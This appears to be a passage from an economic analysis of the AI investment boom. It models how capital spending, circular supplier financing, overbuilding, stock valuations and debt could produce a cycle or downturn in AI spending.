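By 2026 the gap between the methods' estimates had become much wider. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% GDP growth over three quarters to AI investment. In the third quarter, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, which Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, partly attributes to the AI buildout. But the economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to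 growth that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted, leaving a net contribution close to zero.

An estimate of zero is probably too low. Goldman Sachs points out that the investment statistics undercount semiconductors. If the accounts record a chip fully as an import but only partly as investment, they subtract more from GDP than they add. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects AI to raise US growth in 2027 by 0.6 percentage points with semiconductor investment counted and by 0.2 without it.

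Estimates net of imports are the better guide to how AI spending affects American incomes, and so to the feedback loop. But none of these figures is a multiplier, because they measure only the first round of spending and leave out what its recipients do with the money. Chinn suspects that the multiplier on most AI capital spending is small, except for data-centre and power-station construction.

### Why level spending adds nothing to growth

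AI spending's contribution to growth depends on how much that spending changes from year to year. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, report analysts' average forecasts that the five largest builders will spend $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. The five spent $381 billion in 2025, so spending would rise by $511 billion in 2026 and $239 billion in 2027. Spending in 2027 would be 27% higher than in 2026, but would add less than half as much to growth. The analysts' 2026 figure is well above the companies' own plans of about $795 billion, but if 2026 spending matched those plans and 2027 spending matched the analysts' forecast, the annual increase would still shrink, from $414 billion to $336 billion.

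Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 1.8% and AI investment adds 0.4 points, for a total of 2.2%. If AI spending stays at its new level the next year, growth drops to 1.8%, even though data-centre builders have as much work as before. If spending returns to its level before the increase, growth drops to 1.4%. In the first case, AI investment contributes nothing to growth but doesn't reduce it, although forecasters sometimes describe this as AI "dragging on" the economy.

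Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, thinks AI's boost to US growth will peak in late 2026 or early 2027, while investment is still rising (Lichtenberg, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026). The bank forecasts that global AI investment will grow from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, with the largest change relative to GDP in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). Real GDP also excludes price increases, and Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter.

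In the multiplier-accelerator model, investment that levels off can then fall, because the part of demand that depends on investment grows only when investment does. Suppose net investment has been rising by $300 billion a year. If f is 0.01, that rise adds $3 billion a year to AI demand, and if v is 3, firms need $9 billion of new equipment each year to meet the added demand. When investment levels off, they no longer need that equipment, but a $9 billion drop would be hard to notice in a total of several hundred billion.

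New data centres also start to sell services at about the time that spending on them stops rising. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a rack of 72 processors that costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a rack like this and spend about $0.2 million running it. At these prices, a year's sales from a new data centre are about as large as the investment, so rising sales could replace the growth that rising investment had contributed. That assumes the racks are fully used and customers pay list prices, which large customers don't. Also, only sales to final users count directly towards GDP. If a car maker rents the rack, the payment is a cost of making cars. If OpenAI uses it to train a model, the national accounts can record the payment as investment in research, even if OpenAI is spending a supplier's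 money.

### Share prices and shoppers

AI also raises consumption through the stock market, because optimism about AI has raised share prices and shareholders spend some of their gains. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman estimate that this wealth effect added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year, equivalent to 0.25% of GDP. Allen thinks the effect comes mainly from richer households, which own most of the shares and do much of the spending.

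Bivens estimates how much a fall in share prices would reduce consumption. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, priced at roughly 40 times earnings. If the ratio fell to 30 and earnings didn't change, households would lose $10 trillion. The usual estimate is that people spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so consumption would drop by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. EPI therefore treats share prices as a bigger but more fragile support for the economy than data-centre construction. But Bivens wrote before most of the 2026 increase in capital spending, so his ranking may no longer hold.

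Here too, once households have adjusted their spending to higher share prices, those prices have to keep rising to boost consumption further.

The wealth effect feeds back into AI demand almost as weakly as wages do. If 1% of the lost $200 billion would have been spent on AI, AI companies lose $2 billion in sales, or $4 billion with a multiplier of two. A crash would hurt them far more by making it harder for AI developers to raise the money they need to rent computing, but that effect is part of the industry's own loop.

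### Suppliers that pay their customers

That loop is much shorter. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, traces one payment. On 1 October 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion that it had raised by selling bonds. OpenAI uses such money to pay data-centre rent to an energy company in SoftBank's group and to pay Nvidia for chips. Nvidia also guarantees the rent and owns shares in OpenAI.

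The most systematic count is *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), which examined 972 investment links among 1,246 companies. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms. Deals in which the investor and recipient also had a supply relationship made up 46.4% of deals between AI firms by value but only 16.1% by number, so circular deals tend to be larger. Frost and colleagues don't regard these deals as shams, since a developer may accept a supplier's money to secure scarce chips, and a supplier often knows more about a developer's prospects than a bank does. But they warn that the deals make the industry less transparent and add to the risks for the wider economy.

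Nvidia is the largest single source. Its stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, according to Lee's reading of its quarterly report. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for land, power and buildings at a data centre in Ohio. OpenAI will use the site, and Nvidia is its only chip supplier. Press reports in July had put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, and Francis uses the difference to warn against adding up figures from headlines.

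Amazon and Alphabet do something similar with Anthropic, which rents their data centres. Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, while Alphabet added $10 billion in 2026 to its earlier stake. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, argues that the indirect effect of these investments mattered as much as the direct one, because backing from two such companies persuaded others to invest.

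The developers have committed to spend much more than suppliers have given them. Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and about half falls due before the end of 2030. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported $750 billion for OpenAI in September. These commitments measure demand, though they are often quoted as the amount of money circulating between suppliers and developers. Customers and outside investors will have to provide most of the money.

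### How strong the industry loop would have to be

Let s be the share of each year's gross investment that returns as demand for computing the next year. Gross investment is the right base because Nvidia can invest its profits from both replacement chips and additional ones. As before, X is demand from outside the loop, v is the capital-output ratio, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year.

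D(t) = X(t) + s × I(t−1)

I(t) = v × [D(t) − (1 − d) × D(t−1)]

The second line is the usual stock calculation, with replacement included. Putting the first line into it gives

I(t) = v × [X(t) − (1 − d)X(t−1)] + vs × I(t−1) − (1 − d)vs × I(t−2)

As in Samuelson's model, the factor r by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each period solves a quadratic equation:

r² − vs × r + (1 − d)vs = 0

Investment swings if vs is below 4(1 − d), and the size of the swings changes by √((1 − d)vs) each year. They persist only if

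**(1 − d)vs ≥ 1**

With v = 3 and d = 25%, s has to be at least 0.44. Suppliers and cloud companies would have to return at least 44 cents of every dollar of investment to their customers within a year, and the customers would have to spend all of it on renting computing power.

The next table shows how much gross investment would change, in billions of dollars, if outside demand dropped by $10 billion a year and stayed there. Each change is relative to what investment would have been without the drop.

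| Year | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −16.5 | −34.5 | −52.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −18.3 | −52.5 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −5.5 | −0.7 | −27.2 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −7.9 | +4.2 | +10.8 |
| 6 | −7.5 | −8.6 | −3.2 | +39.3 |

At s = 0.5 the swings grow, and the next low, in years 10 and 11, is $77 billion. At 0.3 the swings die out, but companies still cut $83 billion over three years in the first slump, compared with $45 billion without the loop. At 0.1 they cut $52 billion. A loop too weak to sustain a cycle can therefore still deepen a single downturn, which is the more relevant risk for AI.

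This is an illustration that uses round numbers for v and d, and the result is sensitive to v. If v were 2, s would have to reach 0.67. The rack that costs $4.5 million and rents for at least $6.6 million implies a v below 0.7, and no s below 1 would be enough at that level. That v is too low for the industry as a whole because it assumes list prices and full use, but it is a reason to doubt values far above 3.

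A rough estimate of s is possible for 2026. Nvidia's stakes grew by $58.8 billion in half a year, or about $118 billion at an annual rate. Adding the $15 billion from Amazon and Alphabet gives $133 billion, or 17% of the roughly $795 billion that the five largest builders plan to spend. But about half of Nvidia's increase was in listed shares, whose prices can rise without Nvidia paying anyone. If only the increase in its private stakes was new money, s is 0.09. The estimate leaves out smaller deals and counts every dollar as spent on computing within a year, although some goes to salaries or stays in the bank.

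Adding the full $105 billion Ohio guarantee, as if Nvidia had paid it out in a single year, raises s to 0.30, still below 0.44. This overstates the feedback, because Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee unless OpenAI fails to pay. The guarantee also supports data centre construction directly, and construction spending is itself investment. The accelerator applies fully only to money spent on rent, because each dollar of rent is demand that requires v dollars of equipment.

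The BIS figure of 55.2% is a share of the money invested in AI firms, while the denominator of s is company spending on chips and data centres, which is far larger. The most common error is to use the BIS figure as s, which would put the industry well above the threshold.

The model's weak point is its assumption that s stays the same from year to year. Suppliers decide how much to invest, and Nvidia's stakes nearly tripled in six months. When orders weaken, a supplier could delay the fall by lending its customers more, or it could stop lending. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to drop sharply now that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has left, because a successor may be less willing to finance customers. If suppliers withdrew $50 billion a year that developers had been spending on rented computing, the accelerator with v at 3 would cut investment by $150 billion in the first year,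 nearly a fifth of what the five builders plan for 2026. Other customers would probably take over some of the capacity while it remains scarce. Suppliers could withdraw without any change in AI's abilities, although a disappointing year for new models would be an obvious time to do so.

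## Allowing for expectations and construction delays

A cloud company orders a data centre years before it opens, because it has to find land, secure power and put up the building before it can install chips. It therefore builds for the demand it expects. In most of the calculations so far, companies match their equipment to each year's demand as it arrives. With a delay, a much milder slowdown can make spending fall.

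### Building for demand that doesn't arrive

Suppose demand for computing is 100 and has been growing by 80% a year. Builders expect two more years like that, so they order enough capacity to reach 100 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 324. Demand actually grows by 40% a year and reaches 196. It never fell, but builders now own 65% more capacity than customers want. If they replace worn-out machines and add nothing, the time demand needs to catch up is

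2 × ln(1.8/1.4) / ln(1.4) = 1.5 years

If they stop replacing machines too, and a quarter wear out each year, the excess is gone in about ten months.

Purchases of equipment fall by 83% in the meantime. Builders buy 189 units in the second year, 144 to expand and 45 to replace worn-out ones. In the third year demand reaches 274 units and they still have 243 after wear, so they buy 31. If they had expected 40% growth from the start, they would have bought 65, 91 and 127 units in the three years. The threshold growth rate for a stock that has been growing by 80% is 33%, so a slowdown to 40% makes purchases fall only if builders don't expect it.

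The longer the construction delay, the smaller the slowdown in growth needed to cause a downturn. The next table assumes that builders notice the slowdown after its first year, expect it to last, and cut the earliest orders they still can.

| Time from order to opening | Purchases fall if growth drops below | Change in purchases if growth drops to 40% | Time to absorb the excess at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
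| No delay | 33% | +11% | none |
| 1 year | 55% | −42% | 0.7 years |
| 2 years | 63% | −83% | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 67% | −100% | 2.2 years |

Servers usually take less time to deliver than buildings and power lines take to build. A builder that notices the slowdown early can finish its data halls and leave some empty. Chip purchases would then fall roughly as they do with a one-year delay, while construction would fall as it does with a two- or three-year delay. Since chips and servers make up most of the spending, the 83% drop is probably too steep for total capex, even if forecasts are this wrong.

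Excess capacity may also be hard to see, because owners can cut their prices until the machines are busy. If use rises by 1% for each 1% cut in price, rents have to fall by 40% to fill all 324 units. The owners then earn no more than 196 units would have earned at the old price, so they still have no reason to build. Rents are therefore better evidence than full data centres of whether builders forecast correctly.

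Whether slower growth does harm depends on how this year's growth compares with what builders planned for, not with last year's growth. If builders had expected growth to halve, the halving would do no harm.

### Would builders see it coming?

Economists who assume rational expectations would object to this example. In their models, people use all the information they have and don't keep making the same mistake. Builders know that no market grows by 80% a year forever, so they would order less before the slowdown arrived.

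Expectations might even smooth out a slowdown that would otherwise reduce purchases. Suppose everyone knows that growth will drop from 80% to 20%, well below the threshold. If companies matched their equipment to demand each year, purchases would fall from 58 units to 45. But suppliers who foresee the weak year will charge more in the strong one, so some buyers will wait. If companies buy 51 units each year instead, they are 8% short of capacity for one year, but purchases don't fall.

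Suppliers and forecasters expect some slowing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. It now forecasts growth of about 75% for the fiscal year that covers most of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia is already planning for a slowdown of that size, so only a larger one would be a surprise.

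The objection rules out predictable mistakes, but rational builders can still be wrong. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. Units of capacity between 196 and 324 then have only a 50% chance of finding customers. At the list prices quoted earlier, a rack of 72 processors earns at least $6.4 million a year after running costs. At Wachter and Wachter's yearly cost of 40 cents per dollar of capital, owning the rack costs about $1.8 million a year. A builder would therefore order it even with only a 28% chance of renting it out. With a 50% chance, builders would expand capacity to 324, knowing they were as likely as not to end up with far too much. Real customers pay less than list prices, and this calculation ignores how other builders' capacity affects rents, but shortages still make it sensible to risk overbuilding.

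There is also evidence that builders in other industries aren't rational in this sense. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied the ships that carry dry cargo such as ore and grain. A new ship takes two to four years to arrive. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand prices were high and owners ordered many new ones, but the returns that followed were low. High earnings didn't last, largely because the new ships arrived and competed for the same cargo. Greenwood and Hanson explain this pattern with two errors. Owners expected changes in demand to continue for longer than they did, and they partly ignored how many ships their competitors would build in response. When Greenwood and Hanson estimated their model, they needed both errors to match the data.

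The second error can cause overbuilding even if everyone forecasts total demand correctly. Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the market and know that demand will grow from 100 to 196. Each expects to raise its share to 35% and builds for that. Together they build 274 units, which is 40% too many. That excess equals a year's growth in demand.

AI builders can follow their rivals' plans more easily than shipowners can, since a handful of companies do most of the building and announce their plans every quarter. But a company that expects the industry to overbuild may still go ahead because it thinks its rivals will be left with the unused data centers. This race for market share makes the cycle more severe, and it also postpones the downturn because the first company to cut investment loses share to the others. The excess capacity should disappear faster than it does in shipping,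 where vessels last for decades.

### Caballero's self-fulfilling crash

In the overbuilding example, builders cut spending because demand is lower than they expected. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), describes a crash that can start without demand first falling short of expectations. Investors in the model have rational expectations.

Investment in the model depends on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If the stock market values a data centre at more than its construction cost, building another one is profitable. The capital stock grows at the rate

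ψ × ln(q) − δ

where δ is the rate of wear and ψ (psi) measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. In his example ψ is 3 and δ is 5%.

In a standard model, each additional machine earns less than the one before, so the economy settles at a single level of capital. AI changes this because it can do workers' tasks. Adding AI equipment is like adding workers as well as machines, so the return on capital stops falling over a middle range of capital. Income also shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. More saving lowers interest rates, so owners accept a lower return.

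These two effects allow two end states. In Caballero's example, a unit of capital earns about 5.8 cents a year throughout the middle range. When companies first start to use AI, owners require more than 6 cents, so adding capital isn't worthwhile. By the time AI has taken over all the tasks it can, owners require less than 5.7 cents, and the same investment is profitable. The economy can settle with little capital, no AI and an interest rate of about 1.4%, or with much more capital, a lot of AI and a rate of about 0.5%.

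Getting from the low state to the high one takes a boom, which Caballero divides into six steps:

1. Investors become optimistic together.
2. Share prices jump, so q rises above its normal level.
3. Companies build rapidly because building is profitable.
4. They put AI to work, which keeps returns up and shifts income to owners.
5. Owners save more and interest rates fall.
6. Capital reaches its high level and q returns to normal.

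In this theory, nobody would build without high valuations, and the wealth that building creates eventually justifies them. Interest rates can stay high for much of the boom, so today's high rates don't contradict the theory.

The danger comes midway, and Caballero names bad news about AI capabilities, a financial shock and a change of mood as possible triggers. If share prices drop far enough, companies stop building, and interest rates never fall to the level that would have justified the old prices. The pessimists then turn out to be right, and the economy returns to the low state. In his formula, investment is extremely sensitive to valuations. When q is 1.10, companies spend 29% of the value of the capital stock each year and the stock grows by 24%. If a 9% fall in valuations brings q down to 1, gross investment stops and the stock shrinks by 5% a year.

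Slower capability growth could therefore start a collapse much larger than its direct effect on demand. But any other event that changed enough minds could do the same, so a crash after a disappointing model wouldn't prove that capability caused it. Strictly speaking, slower capability growth wouldn't cause the downturn alone, because it would only trigger the change in beliefs that caused nearly all of the fall.

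Caballero calls his paper a "possibility argument" and doesn't claim that current valuations fit it. He picks ψ for illustration, so the 9% in this example is not an estimate of how far shares would have to fall. The model also covers a whole economy in which AI changes how income is divided between workers and owners, a much larger change than the boom has produced so far. It contains no explicit risk, but investors who thought a crash was likely would pay less for shares from the beginning, and the boom might not start.

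### A network model of an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI collapses, as it did in the late 1980s after companies lost faith in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, offer a model in which such a collapse can come from the market's own workings. For a single technology it has three equations:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

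change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Demand here means unmet wants. Sales use it up, and it grows back towards the size of the market. Sales equal α × supply × demand and attract new investment, which later increases supply. Roman and Bertolotti call α the investment rate, though it measures how quickly sales happen and bring in money, not how much companies invest.

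With their numbers, the technology dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. Above 0.005, it cycles forever without any outside shock, because investment responds so strongly that the new supply uses up demand faster than demand can recover. Sales then drop, investment follows, and supply shrinks until enough demand has built up for another boom. Investment here depends on the level of sales, unlike in the accelerator, but the delay between investing and supplying has a similar effect.

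The full model links ten technologies in a network, with an average of five neighbours each. A technology's market grows when demand for its neighbours exceeds demand for it, at a speed set by the diffusion rate, σ. When α is 0.001, the network is steady if σ is 0.001. If σ is 0.005, demand swings chaotically and finally collapses to zero. The critical value of α is inversely proportional to the size of the market, which helps to explain why the same level of enthusiasm can begin to produce cycles as the market grows. For example, if the market grows from 100 to 500, the critical value drops from about 0.005 to 0.001.

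The model's connection to data is weak. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and say that they didn't calibrate them to a real system. Their main empirical comparison is a visual one between a graph of the model's swings and a record of 6.1 million trades, made between 2017 and 2021, in NFTs, digital collectibles that had their own boom. NFTs need no factories or power stations, so the comparison provides no evidence about construction delays. Deciding whether AI is past the critical value would require an estimate of α from AI sales and spending, which the paper doesn't contain. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new winter is "structurally plausible" but don't predict when it would happen.

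The equations also give little support to the idea that slower capability growth causes a winter. The model's closest equivalent to capability growth is σ, the speed at which advances in one technology enlarge the market for others. Lowering σ moves the model away from boom and bust. Roman and Bertolotti mention technological stagnation as a possible cause of a collapse in demand, but that collapse would have to come from outside their equations.

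### Backlogs, duplicate orders and physical limits

A backlog of orders softens a downturn at first, because suppliers keep delivering after new orders weaken. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix said in October 2026 that demand was twice its supply and that it had sold its output through 2029, according to a headline linked in 李's *微软电话会* (2026). If customers really need that much memory, their orders could fall by half before the company's shipments fell.

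A backlog protects cloud companies only to the extent that their customers can pay. About half of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments falls due over the next five years, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). That averages around $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of $68 billion. Cloud companies can count on this money only if Anthropic keeps growing, so a slowdown in demand for AI would make the backlog less reliable just when they needed it.

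Commitments can also leave a supplier exposed if demand falls. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than four times its latest quarterly revenue. These are Nvidia's own promises, not a backlog of customer orders. They protect the firms that sell to Nvidia, but if its customers cut their orders, Nvidia is left with components it has agreed to buy. It would then have good reason to cut prices or lend customers more, which could keep chip shipments up for a while and add to the eventual excess.

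Shortages make order books less reliable because buyers who fear a long wait may order the same thing twice and plan to cancel one of the orders. Suppose customers need 100 machines and order half of them twice, so suppliers receive orders for 150. By the next year supply has caught up, nobody orders twice, and customers need 120. Orders fall by 20% although the need for machines has grown by 20%. Suppliers that expanded to make 150 have spare capacity, so the swing is worse for the makers of chip-making tools. Duplicate orders amplify the cycle, but large advance payments discourage them, which is one reason to trust prepaid orders more than letters of intent.

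Limits on power and memory mostly make the cycle milder, because they keep builders from acting on their most optimistic forecasts. This is Hicks's ceiling applied to one industry. In the overbuilding example, suppose builders want capacity to grow by 80% a year but suppliers can deliver only enough for 50%. After two years capacity is 225 instead of 324, and demand, at 196, catches up about five months later. Purchases then fall by 6% instead of 83%.

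Supplier delays also push spending into later years. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of outside capacity when it lowered its 2026 forecast, and 李 reports that the company expects its spending to grow somewhat faster in the first half of 2027, partly because those deliveries will arrive then. IREN, one of its suppliers, has moved a target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If such delays made spending dip in 2026 and jump in 2027, the pattern would look like a cycle in demand even though only the timing had changed.

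Physical limits stop softening the cycle when they ease suddenly. High memory prices encourage memory makers to build factories, and if several open together after demand has slowed, the shortage ends when data-centre builders no longer need the extra memory. A limit can also tighten enough to cut spending by itself. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the US in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If builders had planned to add 30% more capacity in 2028 than in 2027, losing 30% of it would leave additions 9% lower than in 2027. That would be an exogenous shock, and spending could recover once building resumed because customers would still want the missing capacity.

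### How markets and builders reacted to news

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for GPT-4 were $79 million. Later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's figures. According to Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, investors took the release as news that AI needed far fewer chips than they had assumed.

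Chip companies' shares fell the most. Nvidia dropped 17% in one day and lost $589 billion of market value, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* describes as the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Shares of companies that buy the chips moved much less. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon and Meta rose slightly.

The expected drop in demand for computing never came. Investors had in effect assumed that use would respond only weakly to lower prices. But the five largest builders spent 69% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, weekly use grew 14-fold in the year after the release. These figures don't prove that cheaper models caused the growth in spending, since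 models also became much more capable over the same period and users gave them longer tasks, but they do suggest that a fall in chip makers' share prices is a poor forecast of what builders will do.

Investors reacted differently in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. This model also performed nearly as well as the best available, but it was priced nearly as high. Nvidia fell 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sell competing models, fell 35% and 17%. Taboga concludes that investors saw Kimi K3 as a new competitor, whereas they had seen the 2025 release as a threat to chip sales. He warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings both times, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares and following a renewed escalation of the war between the US and Iran.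 Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model, which doesn't suggest an excess of computing.

Both releases brought news of progress, so neither tests how investors or builders would respond if progress slowed. They are also a weak test of Caballero's crash, because the builders' own valuations barely changed in 2025.

The sell-offs of autumn 2026 were larger and had little to do with capability. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes this partly to concern about how much the builders were spending and partly to a weak forecast from Intel. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, notes that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all said that week that they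 would keep investing heavily. A few days later, midterm voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia was down 9% and AMD 15%.

By 20 November, shares were falling on fears that the spending boom had passed its peak. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said there was no compelling evidence of this yet, and two days earlier Nvidia had reported record revenue. That same day, METR published its finding that time horizons were growing ever faster, so slower capability growth wasn't the reason shares fell. Wood thought investors were mainly afraid that Nvidia would stop financing the smaller cloud companies.

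A loss of confidence could reduce spending soonest at those smaller companies, whereas a hyperscaler with plenty of cash can keep building through a bad month on the stock market. By 5 November, shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that depend on outside money, had fallen by half or more in a month, and Reuters reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record.

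## Allowing for borrowing and limits on cash

The calculations so far assume that companies can pay for all the equipment they want. If they can't, spending can fall even while demand is growing fast enough to justify more spending. The neoclouds whose shares halved in the autumn of 2026 still had customers waiting for capacity, but investors doubted they could keep borrowing enough to build it.

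### Minsky adds money to the accelerator

In a 1957 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Hyman Minsky studied how financing limits the accelerator. In a boom, companies want to invest more than people have saved out of their recent income. The rest has to come from idle cash or new bank loans. If neither is available, interest rates rise until companies want to invest no more than people save, and the accelerator can't produce a boom.

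In Minsky's examples, people spend 0.8 of the previous period's income, and companies want to invest four times the latest rise in income. With unlimited finance, income would grow faster and faster. In one example, the economy has $100 of money and each dollar can change hands only twice a period, so income can't exceed $200.

| Period | Income | Investment wanted | Investment financed |
|---|---|---|---|
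| 2 | 128 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 174 | 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 200 | 184 | 61 |
| 5 | 200 | 104 | 40 |
| 6 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

The idle cash has run out by period 4, so income can't rise in period 5. Companies then have no reason to expand in period 6, and income falls. This works like Hicks's ceiling, but the economy runs out of money instead of workers.

In another example, banks lend an extra $10 every period, which limits income growth to $10 a period. Companies want to invest $40 each period but can't finance all of it. Saving grows with income, and in period 7 saving and new loans together reach $42, more than companies want. Income then rises by only $8, investment drops to $32, and income falls in period 8. The downturn comes when lenders have money to spare, so easier credit doesn't prove that the danger has passed.

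Minsky also considered banks that lend without limit. In that case, saving pays for two thirds of investment in the first period but only 19% in the fourth, and debt pays for the rest. He expected borrowers and lenders to become more cautious as debts grew, so that the same rise in income would lead to less investment. The strength of the accelerator would then depend on interest rates and companies' existing debt. The capital-output ratio v still determines how much equipment AI companies need, but they can order only as much as they can finance.

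### When collateral loses value

Lenders may also offer less credit to a borrower whose assets have lost value, so the borrower buys less equipment or sells some of what it has. This lowers asset prices further and weakens other borrowers. Economists call this loop the financial accelerator, which is separate from the accelerator in Samuelson's model.

Suppose a company owns chips worth $100 million and owes $70 million, the most its lenders allow. The chips then lose 20% of their value. The company still owes $70 million, so its own stake shrinks from $30 million to $10 million. At the same 70% limit, that stake supports only $33 million of chips, a third of what the company could finance before. If lenders insist on the limit, it has to sell $47 million of chips, probably to buyers who know it has no choice.

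AI chips lose value quickly even in good times, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, cites an index in which the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025, or roughly 34% a year. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts the fall at half or more over five years, or at least 13% a year. The next table assumes that resale values fall as fast as rents, and that the owner borrowed 80% of the price and repays it in equal parts over five years.

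| Years after purchase | Loan outstanding | Chip value, falling 34% a year | Chip value, falling 13% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 64 | 66 | 87 |
| 2 | 48 | 43 | 76 |
| 3 | 32 | 28 | 66 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 57 |

The loan exceeds the value of the chips after two and three years at the faster rate of decline, but never at the slower rate. The faster rate comes from before the 2026 shortages, which may have slowed the decline. A long contract at a fixed rent also protects the lender, because the market price then matters only if the customer stops paying or the contract ends before the loan does.

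Faster progress in chips therefore encourages companies with cash to replace their old machines sooner, but it leaves companies that borrow against those machines with less to invest.

### From profits to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment out of profits. Aldasoro and colleagues describe how AI investment has become so large that these companies are turning to bonds, leases and loans. Private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with companies and usually hold until repayment, has grown especially fast. Private credit to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and from less than 1% of all private credit loans to nearly 8%. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Their category covers AI, big data and cloud technology, so not all of this money pays for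 data centres.

Lenders charged these companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other sectors. The AI loans were nearly twice as large on average, at $169 million, but no more likely to have collateral. Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between these ordinary interest rates and very high share prices, and suggest that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future profits. But both prices could be right, because a lender never receives more than the agreed interest, however successful AI becomes. A company with an average risk of default and a small chance of enormous profits could therefore pay ordinary interest rates and have expensive shares.

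More recent figures are much larger. In June 2026, JPMorgan expected debt to fund about $4.1 trillion of $5.5 trillion in AI and data-centre spending by 2030, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). The Bank of England estimated in November that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. That is about 38% of what the five largest builders plan to spend this year, although companies can also use bonds to repay old debt.

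The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It names lower expectations of AI revenue as one event that could strain that financing. So far, it has found little spillover between markets.

### A hyperscaler and a neocloud

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's business brought in about $42 billion in cash and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.1 billion. Without borrowing or using its savings, Alphabet would have had to cut its capital spending by 18%.

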